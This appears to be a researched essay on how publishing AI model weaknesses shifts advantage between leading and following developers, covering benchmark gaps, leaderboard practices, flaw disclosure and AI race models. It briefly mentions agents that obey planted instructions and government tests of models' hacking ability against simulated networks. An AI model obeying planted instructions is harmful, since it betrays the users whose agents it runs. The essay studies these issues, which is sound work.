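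During the summer, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a shorter gap in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On one of the networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so followers had caught up somewhat on its tests.

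### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and for a few weeks the gap seemed to have nearly closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that in tests by the evaluator Arena, K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites.

K3's measured gap behind the US frontier depended on the test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put the gap at 1.2 to 1.6 months on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and at 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index. More than half the weight in the Artificial Analysis index went to agent tasks and short coding tasks, which K3 was good at. On FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

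Moonshot published results for 35 tests, and K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them. As scaling01 points out, the 35 included no tests of hacking or of handling very long texts, and hardly any serious mathematics.

People who studied the launch closely gave K3 less praise than it got in the headlines. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, praised its scores but thought it showed signs of tuning to tests at the expense of broader ability. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at least four months behind, with six as his best guess. The newsletter Interconnects estimated three to five months. These are informed opinions rather than measurements, but both estimates are closer to the longer of scaling01's two figures.

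A week after K3's launch, the British and American institutes published joint tests of its hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On a public test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never managed to run code of its own choice, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. In an attack on a simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best closed models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It also did better than GLM-5.2. The assessment does not give the gap between K3 and the best closed models in months.

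The gap also looks longer when measured by how long followers will take to match the newest closed models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Based on the trend in Chinese models' scores, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach its level in March 2027, 11 months later. The projection is much less certain than a measurement, but it shows how followers can be about five months behind and still need much longer to catch up when leaders have just made a large jump.

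Later estimates still varied. In a September report, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimated the gap at 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime, and leaders had released better models, so it's unclear how much of that difference was new. In December, Raschka estimated that K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind.

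### Why followers do better on public tests

Leaked questions are the most obvious explanation. Leaks can happen without cheating, because public questions and answers spread across the internet and end up in training data. A model that has memorised the answers should do much worse on newly written questions of the same kind, and it may be able to recite the old ones. OpenAI showed that leaders' models can recite some of the old questions.

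A developer can also train towards a test without using its questions. It might generate thousands of small Python repairs because it knows customers and journalists will look at SWE-bench Verified. Its model should then do well on new repairs too, but not on a very different task, such as rewriting a program in another language. The drop from SWE-bench Verified to PortBench fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with followers' models being weaker at long and difficult tasks.

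Training of this kind can produce a real improvement on a narrow kind of task. Customers can tell this from mere improvement at test questions, which is impossible from test scores alone, because they bring problems that don't look like test questions. DeepSeek's survey of staff who coded with V4 every day provides some evidence of this sort for the model's coding ability, though these users work for the company.

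If a test's subject matters more than its secrecy, followers should trail badly on public tests of their weakest subjects, and they do. V4 and K3 both fell far behind on public hacking tests. CAISI (2025) had found the same unevenness in an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 40.0% on Cybench, a public hacking test, against GPT-5's 73.5%, but it was only 7 points behind on SWE-bench Verified and slightly ahead on one public mathematics test. Publishing a test evidently doesn't guarantee that followers will do well on it.

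Bad hosting can make an open-weight model look weaker than it is. To keep their questions from leaking, people who run private tests often avoid Chinese developers' own services and use other companies that host the same weights. Those companies sometimes make mistakes that lower the scores. This may explain part of the longer gap on private tests, but probably not CAISI's result for V4. CAISI ran the weights on rented machines with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and first checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's own score on a test of graduate-level science.

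Leaders may also have had an advantage on some tests that count as private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath questions, and anyone who tests a closed model through its developer's service has to send the questions to that service. An open-weight model can run on the tester's own machines, so its developer doesn't have to see the questions. If this helped leaders much, the gap should be longest on the tests they have seen most of, but there isn't enough data to check that properly. On PortBench, CAISI used cloud services for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, yet GPT-5.5 scored 17 points higher, so receiving the questions can't alone explain GPT-5.5's result.

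CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest in American companies being ahead. If that interest affected its results, CAISI should find longer gaps than foreign testers do. On hacking, where the comparison is closest, it didn't find a longer gap than AISI. CAISI's tests and AISI's short tasks both put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, although AISI isn't a fully independent check because the two institutes work together. A tester can also have an interest in finding a shorter gap. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its estimate of 4.4 months is among the shorter ones. That estimate fits poorly with the simple explanation based on secrecy, though, because METR's test is private.

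### How much of the advantage is a real gain

On the 17 tests, followers were about four months closer to leaders when the questions were public. Four months is probably the most that publishing questions could have helped followers catch up, and only on the kinds of task in those tests. The true figure is likely much smaller, because some of the four months comes from differences in subject, some from hosting, and some from memory or practice that doesn't carry over to other work.

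The rest is real improvement on popular kinds of task, especially short coding tasks. It benefits customers who need small repairs to Python software, whether or not the developer was aiming at a test. But followers would have had good reason to work on coding anyway, so not all of this improvement is due to publication.

To find out how much of a follower's score on a public test comes from having seen the test, someone would have to write fresh questions that closely resemble the public ones and keep them secret. Suppose a follower's model scores 75% on the public test. A score of 72% on the fresh questions would mean it has mostly learned the skill, while 55% would mean much of its public score came from having seen the test. PortBench can't be used to measure this because it changes the task as well as hiding the questions.

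Comparing public tests with private ones also misses any general improvement that followers gain from reading about a weakness, because it would raise their scores on both kinds of test and leave the difference between the two unchanged. That benefit would have to appear as a shrinking gap between leaders and followers on private tests. On the eight private tests, the gap has grown since January 2025, although researchers published a great deal about model weaknesses during that time. AISI found that the gap shrank in hacking, and computing power and much else changed over the same period. Still, the private tests give little sign that published weaknesses have helped followers catch up in general. Estimating $r$, a follower's chance of repairing a weakness it reads about, from its progress on public tests will probably give too high a value.

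## How the form of publication changes who gains

Researchers who find a weakness can publish anything from a single score to a working fix. The more work they leave to the reader, the more the benefit depends on the skill of the reader's engineers.

### From a score to a remedy

Suppose researchers find that several companies' models miscount objects in photographs. At a minimum, they can publish each model's overall score, such as 60% on a test of picture questions. A developer then learns how its model compares with others but not what to fix. A leader with its own picture tests learns almost nothing, while a follower may discover that it has fallen behind and start looking for the reason. The scores are most useful to customers, who only have to choose a model. Without outside scores, customers must rely on the developers' own figures, and developers choose which tests to report, as Moonshot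 AI did with Kimi K3.

A breakdown by type of failure might show that the models get 95% of questions about labels right but only 25% of questions about counting. Any developer can use that to decide where to look first. The breakdown saves little work for a company that already runs an automated search like the one Huang and colleagues built, at least for text questions. Customers lose more if researchers leave it out. An overall score of 60% would badly mislead a shop that wants a model to count its stock.

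Publishing the test questions saves a developer the work of writing and checking its own. Followers probably gain more from this than leaders, who are more likely to have similar tests already. Any developer can also train on the questions, which may partly explain why followers trail by about four months less on public tests than on private ones. But outsiders need the questions to check whether a test is sound. Experts were able to find wrong answers and ambiguous questions in six physics tests only because they could read the tests. Without that audit, policymakers might still believe that leading models are poor at physics.

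An analysis of causes might show that the models shrink photographs so much that small objects merge. A developer can act on that only if it can retrain the part of the model that takes in pictures. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply new knowledge but not to discover it themselves. The paper is about people who might misuse AI research, but the same reasoning applies to competing companies. A leader that would soon have found the cause anyway gains little, and so does a small follower that can't retrain its model. A strong follower such as Alibaba could gain a lot. But if researchers withhold the analysis, safety researchers can't tell whether the same fault might cause more serious failures, for instance in reading medical scans.

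A remedy, such as training examples or code that fixes the problem, is the easiest form of publication to use. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a strong scientific idea matters most to skilled groups, code to less skilled ones, and a finished model to those that can't afford to train their own. Withholding a remedy would therefore hurt weaker developers most, along with university groups and small businesses that adapt open-weight models.

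More detail doesn't always favour followers, though. A follower might gain more from 500 good questions than from a subtle explanation of why models fail them.

### How Chatbot Arena works

Public testing can help large companies most if they receive the details while everyone else sees only the scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made this complaint about Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by popular vote. Its operator, then called LMArena, is now Arena, the evaluator that ranked Kimi K3 highly for building websites.

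A visitor to the site types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Counting wins alone would be unfair, since some models face stronger opponents than others. The site instead estimates a strength $\pi$ for each model, such that model $i$ beats model $j$ with probability

$$P(i>j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}.$$

A model that is twice as strong as its opponent should win two thirds of the time. The method can also compare two models that have never competed directly, as long as they have faced some of the same opponents. The site converts the strengths into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

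Singh and colleagues studied records of 2 million contests from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, so they had an interest in the outcome. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that visitors saw Cohere's open-weight model less often than closed models.

### Private trials before release

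Developers could enter unreleased models under invented names, see how visitors rated them, and release only the version they liked best. The site published scores only for released models. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues traced 27 of these trial models to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

Private trials can raise a developer's published score even if all its versions are equally good. Different visitors vote on each version, so some versions are luckier than others. If $\hat\beta_k$ is the measured score of version $k$ and a developer tests $N$ of them, then for any $N\geq 2$

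$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\hat\beta_1,\dots,\hat\beta_N)\right]>\mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k].$$

The size of this effect is less certain. Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, which can't both be right. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depended on the assumed spread of the versions' scores, which the researchers had picked arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 trials and 3,000 votes, and said it would fade as new votes came in.

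A rough calculation supports the lower figure when the versions are equally good. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the typical random error in a score is about 6 points. The luckiest of 50 equal versions would therefore score about 14 points too high, equivalent to a win rate of 52% instead of 50%. But a developer's versions usually differ in quality, so the top scorer is likely to be better as well as luckier. LMArena regards that as a benefit, since a good test should help people find the best model.

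Singh and colleagues also ran trials on the real site. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that this difference was within the margin of error, but that doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that can choose which score to publish will choose the higher one. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Their margins of error also overlap, but only slightly.

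Even if private trials barely distort the ranking, a developer can use them to learn which version people prefer before its rivals know the versions exist. A company with many promising versions can learn more from this than a company with one. LMArena says that it published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024, that any provider could enter as many as the system could handle, and that larger companies entered more because they develop more. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. But the Cohere researchers say they did not know that some companies were testing several versions until they contacted the organisers in November 2024, so smaller companies may not have known they could do the same.

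Meta, the heaviest user of private trials, released its models with open weights, so the practice didn't favour only closed developers. Meta's trials also misled the public. The leaderboard's organisers said that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model they had ranked was customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They then added the version that people could download.

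### Who received the questions and votes

Visitors' questions and votes are useful to developers because they show what people ask for and which answers they like. Singh and colleagues estimated that 61.4% of this data went to providers of proprietary models, which keep their weights closed. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%, and another 41 models that were more fully open received 8.9%.

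LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9%, and that the study got 8.8% by leaving out open-weight models such as Llama. The study counts those models in a separate group. Its two open groups add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

Some followers also keep their weights closed, so the shares of individual companies better distinguish leaders from followers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the data, 68 times as much as a group of leading academic and nonprofit laboratories that included Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI.

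This is partly because the site showed some companies' models much more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of contests, while no model from Reka, a small company, ever exceeded 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. The site had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Open models were somewhat more likely to disappear in this way.

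How much data a developer received also depended on who hosted its model. A developer that ran its own model for the site received every question visitors asked that model. If another company hosted the model, the developer could request only 20% of the data.

The questions are useful to developers because visitors ask some of them again. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January, so a developer with one month's questions has already seen part of the next month's test.

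To estimate how much the data could help, they trained three versions of a small Cohere model. All three had the same amount of training, but 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data came from the site. They then took 500 difficult questions that visitors had asked and had GPT-4o judge each version's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model.

| Share of training data from the site | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU |
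|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The data more than doubled the model's success on the kind of questions visitors ask but did not improve its score on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge.

LMArena objected that the experiment used a fixed set of questions and an AI judge instead of new questions and human voters. Singh and colleagues chose those 500 questions because the resulting model rankings almost exactly match those from human voters. But that match may not hold for a model trained on the site's own data, so the gain among real voters could be smaller. The experiment also shows only what a company could gain from the data. Nobody has shown that OpenAI or Google trained on it, though both had strong reasons to.

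### What the leaderboard changed

After the dispute, the organisers changed some of their rules. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows every provider to test several versions before release. If a provider tested a model privately, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted since the release. It also keeps a public list of retired models.

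However, Arena still sends the results of private trials only to the model's developer. It also sends the developer visitors' conversations to help improve the model. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time, but the 2026 policy requires neither.

Developers can now also buy analyses of models' strengths and weaknesses, which LMArena began selling in September 2025 with samples of the user feedback behind them. By June 2026 the service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). The company's press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million* names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models. A rich follower like Amazon can buy the same service, and the company promises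 flexible prices for open-weight and nonprofit teams. The free leaderboard shows which models people prefer but gives much less information about why.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

OpenAI has had a similar advantage on FrontierMath, the private mathematics test on which Kimi K3 did poorly. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI paid for 300 of the problems and owns them. Under the agreement, OpenAI could see all 300 problems and the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI may test any company's model, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show anyone else the questions. Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which many of the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know about.

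According to a statement by Epoch AI in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, OpenAI agreed verbally not to train on the FrontierMath material. But OpenAI can benefit without breaking that promise, because its staff can see which kinds of mathematics its models fail at and work on those, while a rival learns only its own score.

Epoch AI can check for a large unfair advantage by comparing a model's scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI has seen with its scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI hasn't seen. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the first group and 42% of the second in the three easier tiers. In the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the first group and 55% of the second. Neither difference is statistically significant. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the same pattern in the hardest tier for an earlier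 model, GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 18% of the first group and 50% of the second.

If OpenAI's models had memorised the solutions, they should have done better on the problems OpenAI had seen, so these results are reassuring. But the 10-point difference in the easier tiers has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so there could still be a substantial advantage. In the hardest tier, the problems OpenAI hadn't seen may simply have been easier. And if OpenAI used its access to choose which areas of mathematics to work on, its models would improve on both groups of problems and the comparison would not show the gain.

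### Withholding questions or examples

Keeping questions private stops most developers from training on them, but one developer may still have access, and fewer people can notice mistakes. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Of the 338 that remain, only 12 are public, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the others. Publishing questions doesn't guarantee quality either, since SWE-bench Verified was public and still contained many faulty tasks.

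Giving every developer the same access can make a private test fairer. According to its *FrontierMath* page, Epoch AI offers developers paid access to the programs that check solutions to a newer collection of unsolved mathematics problems, and promises not to give any company exclusive access. The fee still favours richer companies, but a follower that pays gets the same access as a leader.

Testers can also publish unsolved problems without spoiling the test, because there is no answer for a model to memorise. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in a form that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them with a budget of $300 per problem. But a problem can't be reused in this way once its solution is published, and the approach doesn't work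 for everyday weaknesses, such as miscounting mugs in a photograph, because testers need to know the right answer to detect the mistake.

Researchers can also describe a weakness without giving examples. They might report that models miscount overlapping objects but withhold the photographs. This slows down a follower that has to make its own photographs, but not a leader that already has thousands. For text questions it would hardly slow anyone down, because an automated search can easily produce new examples. Outsiders also have to trust that the researchers described the failures correctly.

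Publishing a small random sample of questions with the models' answers would let readers judge a test's quality without giving most of it away. The researchers could show the rest to independent testers. Google did something similar when it published about a fifth of Humanity's First Exam. The sample should be random because researchers may otherwise pick the most striking examples, which could make a weakness look worse than it is.

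### Telling developers first

People who find a security hole in software often warn the company that makes it and wait for a repair before they publish. Some AI researchers do the same with flaws in models. An obvious objection is that the company they warn learns about its model's flaws privately and for free. That company will usually be a leading developer, because leaders' models have the most users and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run established channels for such reports.

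*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this objection. It compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, draws on consultations with 49 experts, and finds little sign that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. A researcher who wants to warn every company has to fill in a separate form for each, and one who gives up after the first form has helped only that company.

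Researchers can avoid this by telling every developer whose model has the flaw. Longpre and colleagues built a reporting form that makes this much easier. It has six required questions, and the researcher can send the finished report to dozens of developers, security agencies and public databases at once. The form suggests recipients based on the report's content, but the researcher makes the final choice.

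This answers much of the objection, but followers may still be left out. Longpre and colleagues admit that larger organisations may benefit more, because they can afford to build software that processes the reports automatically. Most of the organisations they consulted were North American or European. The developers among them included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai. A researcher would have to make sure that such companies are on the list and test whether their models share the flaw.

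Researchers can use private notice to treat developers equally or to preserve a leader's head start, but not both. In the earlier invented example, publication helped the follower far more than the leader. A private message sent to both companies on the same day would have helped each exactly as much as publication did, so it would also have reduced the leader's advantage.

Private notice can still keep a flaw from people who would exploit it while developers work on a repair. That is a good reason to use it for an agent that obeys planted instructions, but this doesn't apply to a model that miscounts mugs, because attackers can't exploit that flaw.

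### Why software is an imperfect guide

Shevlane and Dafoe explain why publishing security holes tends to make software safer. The maker can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the hole completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers may well have found the hole themselves, so secrecy wouldn't have protected anyone for long.

Shevlane and Dafoe warn that these conditions often don't hold for AI. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that habit. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore expect publication to do less for security in AI than in software, and to do more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases. Their analysis leaves out the other benefits of open research, so it doesn't settle whether researchers should publish.

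Weaknesses in the models themselves, such as obeying planted instructions, are hard to fix completely, so waiting for a full fix could mean never publishing.

Developers can also get a repair to customers of a closed model much more easily than to people who have downloaded an open-weight one, who may keep using the old version. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with door locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete solution was to replace the system, one building at a time. Keeping a flaw secret for a while therefore protects customers of closed models better than people who run open-weight ones, whose copies may still have the flaw when the details come out.

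Those people have more to gain from an early public warning because they can change how they use the model before anyone repairs it. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes a trial in which people publicly reported flaws in OLMo, a very open model. After some of the reports, the developers changed the model's documentation to make clear that it wasn't meant for legal advice. This change required no new training, and users could act on it immediately. According to the paper, however, public reports can also guide attackers until someone fixes the flaw.

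### How long to wait

Researchers can also publish everything after a delay. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students then built and published their own version, partly to show that the delay was futile. One of them told Shevlane and Dafoe that delays in software security often last only about a month.

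A delay changes who gains because companies keep making discoveries of their own in the meantime. In the invented example, where the leader would have found the weakness within one month and the follower within six, immediate publication is worth 1.26 points to the follower. If the researchers wait three months, the leader has already found the weakness and gains nothing, while the follower learns of it three months early instead of six and gains

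$$0.7\times 0.3\times 3=0.63.$$

Publishing a weakness after six months helps neither the leader nor the follower, so the delay protects the leader's lead. But customers spend those months relying on a model for tasks it can't do. If the delay is long enough, the published account will describe a model that hardly anyone still uses.

A delay also achieves little if another group publishes the same finding next week, and researchers sometimes give this as a reason not to wait. Shevlane and Dafoe reject that reasoning and suggest that researchers ask what they would want the whole field to do. For flaws that attackers can exploit, that could mean warning every affected developer and then waiting briefly before publishing. For ordinary failures such as miscounting, a waiting period would mainly keep customers uninformed and give leaders more time to find the problem before followers do.

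## Effects on the spread of capabilities and on racing

If publishing weaknesses helps followers more than leaders, whether that is bad depends on two effects that people often confuse. The first is the spread of capabilities. A follower that reads why its agents stall halfway through long tasks can use that knowledge to fix them and improve its next model. The second is the effect on racing. If the same report includes scores for a dozen models, readers also learn how far apart the developers are, which can lead developers to speed up or slow down even if no model improves.

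A publication can carry signal without much know-how, or the reverse. A leaderboard that gives only overall scores is nearly all signal, while a file of training examples without scores is nearly all know-how.

### When rivals learn how close they are

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show that information can make a race more dangerous. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability lies between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely, and each team chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

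A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. When $e=0$, a team doesn't care who wins, and when $e=1$, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team's safety depends only on its lead over the second-best team, $\Delta$:

$$s=\min\left(1,\frac{\Delta}{e}\right).$$

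If two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the stronger team leads by 0.1 and chooses a safety of 0.2. To overtake it, the weaker team would have to cut its own safety below 0.1, which would make winning worth less than 0.1 to it. Letting the stronger team win is worth $0.2\times 0.5=0.1$, so the weaker team has no reason to overtake. If the stronger team were any more careful, the weaker one would overtake it. With a safety of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80%.

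If the weaker team's capability is only 0.3, the stronger team can choose complete safety. If each team knows only its own capability, and capabilities range up to 1, the stronger team chooses a safety of 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk. Learning that the weaker team is close behind therefore doubles the risk to 80%, while learning that it is far behind removes the risk.

The average effect of information depends on how often rivals turn out to be close and how much they mind losing. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster for two teams:

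| Enmity | Highest possible capability | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both rows, but AI companies can't be completely ignorant because they constantly test their own models. Publication moves them from the fourth column to the fifth, which raises the risk between bitter rivals (first row) and lowers it between milder ones (second row). Armstrong and colleagues point out this exception, though people usually remember only their warning about "too much information".

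In the formula for public capabilities, how carefully the strongest team works depends only on its lead over the team in second place, which in AI is currently another leader. If Amazon moves from six months behind to five, that lead stays the same. In this model, publishing a weakness therefore has no effect on how carefully the leaders work if it helps only followers, until a follower reaches second place.

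### How much a small lead matters

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, but research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the weaker side a chance. Two states race to build a powerful military technology, and each trades safety against performance as before. If their performance levels are $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first state wins with probability

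$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}}.$$

Here $e$ is the constant 2.718, not enmity. The number $m$ is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead in performance improves the odds of winning. At $m=0$, luck alone decides the winner. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time at $m=1$, 73% at $m=5$ and 98% at $m=20$.

When decisiveness is low, cutting corners gains a state very little, so even close rivals stay careful. The main danger then is a weak state that doesn't know how its rival is doing and takes risks in case it can still win. Publishing capabilities reduces that danger. When decisiveness is high, publication does more harm, because two states that discover they are close will sacrifice safety for a tiny advantage.

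In the main simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.9, public capabilities are safer than private ones up to a decisiveness of about 6, and more dangerous above it. At that level, a developer with a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. But publicity may do little harm at high decisiveness. If we put the same enmity and range of capabilities into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, where the better performer always wins, the risk is about 49% whether capabilities are public or private.

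The Cold War offers an example of each effect. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's stock of long-range missiles, hoping that the United States would give up the race. The Americans couldn't check his claims, so they believed they were far behind and built missiles quickly. When they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, by contrast, was public and showed that the two countries were close. The United States had given its own satellite programme low priority, but now hurried and launched one about four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence that the model is right.

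It's hard to say how decisive the AI race is. If customers can easily switch to a better model next month, a short lead only wins some business for a while. But the race would be very decisive if the first company to automate AI research could pull away from everyone else. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of a race between two countries, the value of a small lead also depends on uncertainty about the technology.

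Developers act on what they believe about decisiveness, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress may make a race more dangerous. An accurate account of what models can't do could counter that hype, but such reassurance can also be mistaken. In their own example, they contrast the excitement about language models in 2023 with experts' belief that human-level AI was decades away, and models have since improved much faster than that belief suggested. Describing a weakness that developers are about to fix could similarly calm people who ought to be worried.

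### Information that helps rivals slow down

In both of these models, each side chooses its level of safety once. Real companies can watch each other and respond, which makes information more useful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

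If this risk is high enough, the firms can hold each other to the pace of safety research, because each knows that the other will race if it goes faster. A firm that is ahead may even pause while its rival catches up. If the risk is low, the firms race regardless of what they know about each other.

Between these extremes, secrecy can ruin the arrangement. Suppose safety research advances at half the firms' top speed and new models stay hidden for six months. A firm that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of top-speed work before its rival finds out. Secret racing becomes more tempting the longer models stay hidden. Fudenberg and Koh therefore argue that firms can benefit from revealing internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator such as METR.

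Outsiders' accounts of weaknesses provide little of the information that rivals need to slow down, because they concern models that are already public. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy and hinder cooperation on safety research. The information rivals need may therefore become scarcer as the race speeds up.

### When a follower catches up

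Know-how changes the gap between rivals as well as revealing it. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), examines whether a race becomes more dangerous when the weaker side catches up. In its model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology. At any time, each can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Deploying the most powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt its rival as well.

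In one numerical example, a state that deploys the most powerful version it can build runs an 11% risk of disaster per attempt, while deploying a version one step below its limit carries a 1% risk. A follower one step behind the leader can match the leader's weaker version only by working at its own limit, at an 11% risk. Once the follower has caught up, it can deploy an equally powerful version at a 1% risk.

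If losing the race is half as bad as a disaster, a follower that expects to lose may accept the 11% risk if its version has a fair chance of winning. Catching up then makes everyone safer, because the follower can compete with less risk. But if losing is only a tenth as bad as a disaster, an 11% risk is worse than losing, and the follower waits. After it catches up, a 1% risk may be worth taking, so catching up leads it to deploy.

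The danger also depends on how far behind the follower starts. If even its best version would almost never win, it has no reason to take risks, however much it wants to avoid losing. Help that makes such a follower just capable enough to compete can be the most dangerous kind. Enough help to bring it level with the leader may reduce the danger again.

A company that loses to a rival loses money, which is usually far less bad for it than a disaster that harms it too. For companies, the model therefore mostly suggests that catching up adds risk. A government that fears military domination may see defeat as nearly as bad as disaster, in which case catching up might make a close follower safer. Stafford and colleagues are cautious about drawing policy from this, and suggest that reducing the enmity between rivals may work better than trying to change the gap between them.

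Their model also implies that publishing a safety flaw can make the race more dangerous if it leads to only a partial repair. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful versions whenever the risk per attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the follower waits, and above 20% the leader also waits until the follower catches up. A repair that cuts the risk from 21% to 16% can therefore increase the total danger, because both states now deploy a technology they had been holding back. A more thorough repair would still make the race safer.

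This effect depends on someone having limited the use of an AI system because of its weakness. AI companies already sell agents that sometimes obey planted instructions, so partly fixing that flaw is less likely to backfire. A partial fix could matter more if a company had been keeping an agent away from hospital records, for example, until the agent was safe enough.

### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

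A leader might also share know-how to persuade a follower to stop racing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary paper, describes such a bargain. In the paper, two states build up knowledge of AI, and the first to reach some unknown level wins a large advantage. New technologies sometimes cause accidents that hurt both states. Under the bargain, the follower stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the agreement, both start racing again.

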